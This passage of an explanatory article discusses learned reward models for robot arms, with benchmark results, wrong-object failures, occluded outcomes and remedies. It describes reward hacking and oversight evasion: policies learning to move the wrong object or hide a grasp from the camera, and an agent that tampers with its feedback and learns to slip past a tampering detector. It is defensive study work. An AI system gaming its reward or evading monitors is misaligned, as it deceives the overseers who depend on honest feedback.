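The fix that worked removes the reward for moving the wrong object. After each simulated episode, the program takes the eight moments that Robometer receives as frames, returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, re-renders the images and computes the reward from them. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show its gripper in the air and the drawer in its original position, whereas if it opened the middle drawer, that drawer is still open.

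| | Original images | Re-rendered images |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, successes | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Mean reward, wrong-object failures | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Mean reward, all episodes | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Change in success after training (points) | +10.2 | +14.1 |
| Change in wrong-object failures after training (points) | +10.9 | +1.9 |

With the re-rendered reward, wrong-object failures now earn less than average, and training works as well as it does with the true drawer opening as the reward. In the stacking arrangement where wrong-object stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. Policies trained this way also did better on the real arm, where they opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

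The improvement comes from resetting the objects. When the team re-rendered the final scenes without moving anything back, wrong-object failures grew as before. A cruder rule withheld the reward whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, the starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, so almost no successes were rewarded under this rule, and training cut the number of successes from 88 to 25.

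Re-rendering needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore any moment of an episode, so a team that trains directly on a real arm can't use it. Re-rendering also needs a list of the objects the robot is supposed to move. If the arm has to push a box aside to reach the drawer, putting the box back could produce an impossible picture with the box and the arm in the same place, and the reward Robometer would give that picture is hard to predict.

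### Does accuracy predict the result of training?

The evidence in *RoboReward* seems to point the other way. Its researchers took versions of a reward model from different stages of its training and measured each one's average error on held-out episodes, using a scale from 1 to 5. They then trained policies on each version in three simulated tasks. More accurate versions led to higher success rates, with a correlation of 0.83. On a real arm, the order was the same:

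| Reward for training | Average error in grades | Putting a toy monkey on a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| A person's score, 1 or 0 | – | 75% | 90% |

Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the overall pattern is plausible. A model that gives full marks to a closed drawer, as Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did in one recorded episode, is poorly suited to training a robot.

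The two findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes. *RoboReward* measures how often the policy succeeds, and in *CriticHack* success also rose under both learned rewards. Held-out accuracy doesn't predict which failures will grow alongside the successes. That depends on where a reward model's errors fall, which can differ completely between two models with the same average error. Held-out accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to discard bad reward models, but it isn't enough to approve one.

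RoboReward's developers included training examples that paired videos of successful episodes with commands the robot had not carried out, and their grading rules assign the lowest grade when the robot handles the wrong object. On the drawer task, RoboReward-8B still gave wrong-object failures a mean reward of 0.95, the same as successes. The mean for all episodes was 0.79. Luo and colleagues recommend training on harder examples, in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

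*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) had already reported this weakness in a competing reward model. The researchers trained a real robot arm to move a bowl from a dish rack to a cluttered table. They recorded how often each reward model signalled success during training and whether it was correct.

| Reward model | Correct declarations | False declarations | Success before training | Success after training |
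|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B | 6 | 45 | 20% | 55% |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 20% | 85% |

RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot moved something other than the bowl. The robot's success rate still rose by 35 points, even though 88% of the successes RoboReward reported were false, so a rising success rate is very weak evidence of the reward's quality.

Robometer's record of 18 correct declarations and no false ones is harder to reconcile with the drawer results, where the same cut-off of 0.6 approved most of the wrong-object failures. Chance could explain a small part of the difference, because with so few declarations the true share of false ones could still be as high as 15%. A more likely explanation is that the objects on the table looked different from each other, while the drawers in a cabinet differ mainly in position. The stacking results fit this explanation, since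 Robometer gave low rewards to stacks of the blue decoy and high rewards to stacks of the near-red decoy.

Liang and colleagues also trained Robometer on mismatched instructions. They showed it pairs of videos from different tasks and set the progress target to zero for the video that didn't match the instruction. In unfamiliar scenes, the trained model picked the matching video in 97.6% of such pairs. But different tasks usually involve different movements or different-looking objects, so most of these pairs are easy to judge, like the drawer episodes in which nothing happened. The false-positive count for one scene therefore can't be used to predict the count for another scene with more similar objects.

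### What carries over to one instructor's scores

A classifier trained on one instructor's scores of one peg takes no instruction as input, so it can't misinterpret one as Robometer did. The growth rule and the weighted-average formula for the AUROC still apply, because both are arithmetic and hold for any reward.

As a control in *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier that resembles a one-instructor classifier. They fitted it to 384 drawer episodes, 91 of them successful, using labels of 1 and 0 and the cross-entropy loss. On the second drawer layout, it gave wrong-object failures a mean reward of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for all episodes, so the rule predicted that these failures would not become more common. Across six training runs with this reward, success rose by 15.8 points, while wrong-object failures fell by 1.2 points, which was within the margin of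 error. Training with Robometer from the same start had raised success by 8.4 points. Multiplying the two rewards was no better than using the small classifier alone.

This is encouraging for anyone with a few hundred scores, but the conditions were favourable. The labels came from the simulator and contained no mistakes. Also, 288 of the 384 episodes came from policies that had already had some training, including training on learned rewards, so the classifier had probably seen many wrong-drawer episodes labelled 0. An instructor who scores only early attempts may have very few such episodes.

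The check works just as well on a small classifier. Suppose the fixture has two identical holes and only the left one is correct. The starting policy makes 120 attempts, of which 12 end in the left hole, 6 in the right hole and 102 in neither. The program gives a reward of 1 at the end of an attempt if p exceeds 0.85.

| Outcome | Attempts | Rewarded | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left hole | 12 | 11 | 0.92 |
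| Right hole | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 102 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 120 | 12 | 0.10 |

The classifier is right about 118 of the 120 attempts, or 98%, but still fails the check because 0.17 is more than 0.10. One rewarded attempt is weak evidence, so the instructor should watch it before drawing conclusions. If the gripper was hiding the left hole from the camera, for example, the policy could learn to hide it every time. Attempts like that should then form a separate class, with a mean reward close to 1.

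If the robot receives a reward at every step, the comparison has to use the return. For the hovering peg, a check based only on the final images would have compared a reward of 0.6 for hovering with 1 for insertion, and missed that hovering had the higher return.

Without a simulator to re-render the scene, the instructor can still supply the missing examples. Someone pushes the peg into the right hole by hand, from several angles and with the gripper in the way, and the instructor gives those observations a thumbs-down. After refitting the classifier, the team can repeat the last two steps of the check on the same 120 recordings without moving the robot again, if none of those recordings were used to fit it.

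## When the observation does not show whether the task is done

More scores don't help the model when a success and a failure produce the same observation. They can teach it to reject a peg in the wrong hole, because that looks different from a peg in the right one, at least from some angle.

### Two insertions with the same image

Suppose the arm pushes the peg into the hole twice. The first time, the tip reaches the bottom. The second time, a burr stops the tip 2 mm short, and the peg slides up 2 mm in the gripper while the hand continues to its usual height. The fingers cover the top of the peg, so the camera does not show the slip. The images and the hand position are the same in both attempts, but the peg is seated only in the first.

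The reward model's prediction depends only on the observation, so it must give the same predicted score p to a seated peg and a jammed peg that look the same. Suppose the instructor checks every such attempt with a depth gauge and finds that a share q of them are good. The best prediction is again the share of thumbs-ups, so if 70% of these pegs are seated, the best model predicts 0.7 for all of them. The standard error of its estimate of q is about 0.05 with 100 scores and about 0.005 with 10,000. More scores make the estimate more precise, but they don't help the model distinguish seated pegs from jammed ones.

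No cut-off helps either. A cut-off below 0.7 rewards every jammed peg that looks like this, and the cut-off of 0.85 gives no reward for any seated peg that looks the same.

The share q also changes as the policy trains. If a jammed insertion takes 15 steps and a full one takes 22, then with a discount factor of 0.99, a final reward of 0.7 is worth 0.60 at the start of the jammed attempt and 0.56 at the start of the full one, so the policy drifts towards jamming. Refitting the model on new attempts doesn't stop the drift. If only 20% of the new pegs are seated, the refitted model predicts 0.2 for both jammed and full insertions, which lowers their rewards equally.

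### Who could have seen the difference

The remedy depends on whether the instructor was fooled, the instructor saw something the model didn't, or nobody had the evidence.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the best-known case of a fooled instructor. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People chose between clips of the robot, but they couldn't judge the distance between gripper and object from a single viewpoint. They preferred clips that looked like a grasp, and the policy learned to produce that appearance. A thumbs-up for "the robot is holding the object" would have gone wrong in the same way.

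A reward model can perfectly predict the scores of an instructor who was fooled. Testing it on held-out scores doesn't reveal the problem, because the same instructor makes the same mistake there. The instructor needs better evidence, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people estimate depth. On a real peg, a painted ring that disappears into the hole only when the peg is seated would help in a similar way, as long as the gripper doesn't cover it.

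In the second case, the scores are right but the model can't reproduce them. An instructor standing beside the bench may see the top of the peg from the side, while the model receives only the wrist images. The model then predicts q, however carefully the instructor scores. Adding the side camera or the gauge reading to the model's input fixes this. If that isn't possible, the instructor can keep scoring during training, as in *SLOPE*, so that the reward doesn't depend on the model's view. Showing the instructor a second camera view is a good defence against being fooled, but unless the model receives that view too, it can't reproduce the resulting scores.

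In the third case, neither the instructor nor the model can tell whether the task is done. Under the scoring instruction for the peg, the instructor presses "not sure". The team then has to add a way to detect the outcome, such as a switch at the bottom of the hole. The robot can also open the gripper and back away before the final image so that the top of the peg is visible. Because the peg's length is known, the height of its top shows how deep the tip is.

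To find the cause, the team can measure 20 or 30 doubtful attempts with a gauge and ask the instructor to score them again, using only the images and readings the model receives. If the original scores disagree with the gauge, the instructor misjudged the attempts. If the original scores were right but the new ones are close to guesses, the model's input lacks the evidence needed to judge the task. If the instructor often answers "not sure" both times, the set-up has to change.

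### Joint sensors and cameras

A robot's joint readings are another source of evidence. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) measured how much they reveal about false successes, which are failed attempts that the robot's own check logs as successes. A scripted controller moved a simulated two-armed robot through two tasks, handing over a cube and inserting a peg. The simulator randomly varied the friction and the object's starting position, so some attempts failed for physical reasons, and it recorded the true outcomes.

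For each task, Bedi kept 500 episodes that had passed the robot's check. Of these, 238 cube transfers and 159 insertions had actually failed. One detector received 39 statistics about the speeds of the arm joints. The other received only three numbers from the final camera image: the object's horizontal position, vertical position and area in pixels. Bedi tested each detector on 150 episodes it had not trained on.

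| Task | Detector | False successes caught | True successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joint speeds | 97% | 98% |
| Cube transfer | Camera | 99% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | Joint speeds | 65% | 81% |
| Peg insertion | Camera | 94% | 99% |

The test set for the insertion task contained 48 false successes. The joint detector missed 17 of them and the camera detector missed 3. Failures made up 32% of the insertions before filtering, about 17% of those the joint detector accepted, and 3% of those the camera detector accepted.

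The joint results are probably too good for a real robot. In the first 100 steps of the cube task, the average speed measure was 0.8598 for true successes and 0.8608 for false ones. This gap of 0.001 was useful only because episodes of the same kind were almost identical. Cohen's d, the gap divided by the standard deviation within each group, was about 1. Bedi added no sensor noise. If noise gave this measure a standard deviation of 0.01, Cohen's d would fall to about 0.1, and the two groups would overlap almost completely. In the next 100 steps the gap was 0.007, and the same noise would leave a Cohen's d of about 0.6, so some of the signal might survive, depending on the sensors.

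The controller also helped the joint detector by steering towards the peg's true position, so the arm's path contained information about how far the peg had been displaced. A real robot wouldn't know that position exactly, and a learned policy would move the arm differently. Adding force readings made no measurable difference in the simulation.

The camera's 94% doesn't show that it could tell the two identical insertions apart. Bedi's failed pegs ended up unseated near the socket, where three simple numbers from a clean rendered image were usually enough to identify them. If a peg jammed inside the hole, behind the gripper's fingers, the camera detector would have much less visual information. The study also used a single random seed, so the exact percentages could change in a repeat.

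### A benchmark that labels what the camera shows

Most test sets record whether the robot succeeded but not whether the outcome was visible on camera. In November 2026, Liang and colleagues built a benchmark that records both, called RRM-Bench-1K, for their survey of reward models. It contains 1,117 videos of five types of real robot carrying out 52 tasks under learned policies. Up to three cameras filmed each attempt.

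Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed, failed or undone, and a program turned these marks into a completion score over time. Separately, they labelled whether each view showed enough to judge the task. They found 715 views sufficient, 374 partial and 28 insufficient, so more than a third of the videos lacked some of the evidence needed to judge the task.

The team tested 27 evaluators, including specialised reward models and general vision-language models. The main test compares moments one second apart and checks whether the evaluator's score moved in the same direction as the true completion score. Only 1,702 of the 17,381 changes in the true score were falls. To keep the rises from dominating, the team calculated an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for rises and falls separately, then averaged the two to get macro-F1. An evaluator that always predicts a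 rise gets 0.95 for rises and 0 for falls, so its macro-F1 is 0.474. Half of the 18 specialised evaluators tested with a single camera did worse than that.

#### Motion without effect

In some videos, a robot makes the right movement without getting the result, such as wiping with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that doesn't flip. In one, a robot tips a watering can but doesn't water the plant. The team plotted scores from nine models for this video, and six models' scores stayed the same or rose after the failed watering.

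Across 34 failed attempts, the final score reached the median for completed attempts at the same task in 3% of cases for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but in 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B. The failed attempts also include ones where the robot broke a constraint, such as by using the wrong object, so the percentages don't measure only motion without effect, but the differences are large enough to matter when choosing a model.

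#### Achievements that are later lost

A robot can also complete part of a task and then undo it. In one video, a robot puts books on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over. The scores from five of the nine plotted models dropped to almost zero, but the scores from two others ended higher than they were before the shelf fell.

Only 66 of the 1,702 falls followed the loss of something the robot had achieved. Some evaluators predict falls very often, so their success at detecting these losses must be compared with how often they predict a fall overall.

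| Evaluator | Lost achievements registered as a fall | All changes registered as a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (8B preview) | 68% | 33% |
| Robometer | 55% | 15% |
| VLAC-Cut | 15% | 9% |
| RoboReward | 0% | about 2% |

Robometer has the best margin, but it still missed nearly half of the losses. RoboReward's five grades are too coarse to register most changes.

A classifier that uses only the current image is not influenced by an earlier success, so it can still detect failure if the peg comes out in view of the camera. But a program that ends the episode at the first approval never records the later image. Recording for another second after the gripper opens would catch a peg that springs back out.

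#### Hidden views

To isolate the effect of the camera, Liang and colleagues compared 347 partial or insufficient views with sufficient views of the same attempts. Macro-F1 was lower with the poorer view for 24 of the 26 evaluators in this comparison, by up to 0.129. In one successful attempt, a robot put a bottle opener in a drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera, which faced the drawer front and missed the placement. If used as a reward, the wrist-camera score would have penalized a successful attempt.

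Another 22 videos showed nothing of the task. The team gave the general models pairs of images to classify as forward or backward progress, and six of the seven output "forward" for 55% to 99% of the changes. Given the whole video, the same models produced nearly constant scores, which is more sensible when the task isn't visible.

None of the 27 evaluators could indicate that its evidence was insufficient, partly because the team's instructions left no room for that answer. The instructions for pairs of images required a choice between +1 and −1, and those for whole videos required a number for every image. The specialised models always return a score. The finding is therefore about the outputs available from these systems, and some of the general models might have identified the missing evidence if the instructions had allowed it.

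A prediction of 0.5 from a small thumbs-up classifier can mean that the peg is seated in half of the cases that look like this, or that the network wasn't trained on similar images. The score alone doesn't show which. A second classifier can learn from the observations that the instructor marked "not sure" to recognise views that don't show whether the peg is seated.

The program then has to assign a reward to such a view. Suppose an unskilled policy inserts the peg in plain view in 10% of its attempts, earning an average of 0.1 (ignoring discounting), while hiding the hole behind the gripper earns 0.7 every time, seven times as much. If the program gives an unclear view a reward of 0, hiding earns nothing, and training encourages the policy to move the gripper away at the end. However, correct insertions also go unrewarded until the policy learns to do so.

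### TOPReward on two tests

One of the evaluators, *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026), illustrates how much a result can depend on the test. It needs no training on robot data. It gives an existing vision-language model a video and the statement that the robot completes the task, then uses the log probability that the model's next word is "True" as its score.

In the developers' own test, with 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, TOPReward had an AUROC of 0.965 with a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.939 with an 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.930 for Robometer. The 8-billion version did badly on RRM-Bench-1K. In 28 tasks with several attempts each, it gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt only 38% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. It also gave 56% of the 34 failed attempts a score typical of a success.

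The two tests used different scores. For success detection, Chen and colleagues added two measures, the growth in preference for "True" over "False" during the video and the answer to a direct yes-or-no question about the whole video. RRM-Bench-1K used the plain "True" score, rescaled so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1. If the rescaling is done within each video, as Chen and colleagues define it, a failure whose score rises only from −5.0 to −4.8 ends at 1, just like a success whose score rises from −5.0 to −0.1. Chen and colleagues use the rescaled score only to follow progress within one video, so it was a poor basis for comparing final scores between videos.

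On successful attempts, the correlation between TOPReward's scores and the order of the frames was 0.942 in the developers' test but 0.379 on RRM-Bench-1K. Rescaling can't explain this gap, because stretching a curve doesn't change its correlation with time. The two tests used different videos and different types of correlation, and they may have used different prompts. When Chen and colleagues wrapped their prompt in the format used for chat, the correlation fell from 0.945 to 0.500. Anyone who wants to use TOPReward should therefore test the exact version they plan to run, on their own task. Chen and colleagues also warn that scores may be noisy when a task needs precise alignment and the model can't distinguish intermediate states, which could be a problem for the peg.

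### When one image is not enough

A single image is enough if the question is about the present and the image shows the answer. Several frames help when something visible earlier explains what is hidden now. In the example of the two insertions, an earlier frame might show the peg sliding up in the gripper. Suppose the camera sees such a slip in 90% of the jammed insertions and in 5% of the seated ones, and that 70% of all pegs are seated. The probability that a peg is seated is then

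- after a visible slip: 0.7 × 0.05 / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.11
- without one: 0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.96

With one earlier frame, the model makes two useful predictions instead of the uninformative 0.7. A model also needs several frames if the task depends on what happened earlier, such as pressing a button twice, because the final image may be the same after one press as after two.

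A longer history can cause other errors. Progress usually increases with time, so a model that sees the whole video can learn to raise its score as time passes. On RRM-Bench-1K, a control that reported only the elapsed time had a perfect correlation with frame order. Longer context also made GPT-6.1 Sol less likely to report setbacks. With pairs of images, it caught 36% of the setbacks, and 33% of those it reported were real. With whole videos, it caught only 24%, but 74% of those it reported were real. For the peg, a second or two of history would probably be enough to show a slip without giving the model much information about the elapsed time.

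Extra cameras help if they show what the first one misses. On videos filmed by three cameras, the four versions of Robo-Dopamine gained 0.07 to 0.10 in macro-F1 when they received all three views instead of one. They did better with a poor main view and the two other views than with a sufficient view alone. Part of the gain may come from using the model as intended, since it is designed for three images and the single-camera test gave it the same image three times. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views as tiles in one picture, didn't improve.

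The position of the cameras matters more than their number. With two more cameras above the gripper, the fingers would still cover the peg, and the best prediction would still be 0.7.

### When the robot changes the feedback itself

Besides hiding the outcome, a robot might interfere with the scoring by bumping the instructor's keypad and registering a thumbs-up. If the algorithm credits that thumbs-up to the bump, the policy learns to hit the keypad.

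Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose separating the action the robot takes from the action the supervisor judges. At each step, the algorithm draws two actions independently from the policy. The robot carries out the first, and the supervisor says how good the second would be in the same situation. Only the second action becomes more or less likely as a result.

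Suppose the robot can either work or press a button. The supervisor values working at 1 and pressing at 0, but pressing adds 10 to the next feedback. The policy chooses each action half the time. In ordinary training, working receives 1 and pressing receives 10. With decoupled approval, the robot presses the button half the time whichever action the supervisor is judging, so the feedback for both actions rises by 5 on average. Working then receives 6 and pressing 5, and the policy shifts towards working.

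The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The positions of movable blocks stored the agent's feedback, so the agent could change the feedback by pushing the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
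| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent couldn't change | 6% | 14.8 |

Both approval rows use policy gradient learning algorithms. Most of the improvement came from using approval with a discount factor of 0, as in TAMER, because the agent then gains nothing by preparing to tamper later. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent it hadn't trained on, but the agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and often escaped detection.

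The guarantee holds only if tampering adds the same amount to the feedback for every action. A stuck thumbs-up key breaks this condition because it replaces every score with 1, which leaves nothing to learn from. A gripper in front of the camera also breaks it, because it can make one action look better than it is. The method also needs judgements of proposed actions, but the peg classifier judges whether the peg is in the hole. Uesato and colleagues used a simulated supervisor that already knew the value of each action, whereas a person would make mistakes. For a single arm on a bench, mounting the cameras and the keypad out of its reach is simpler.
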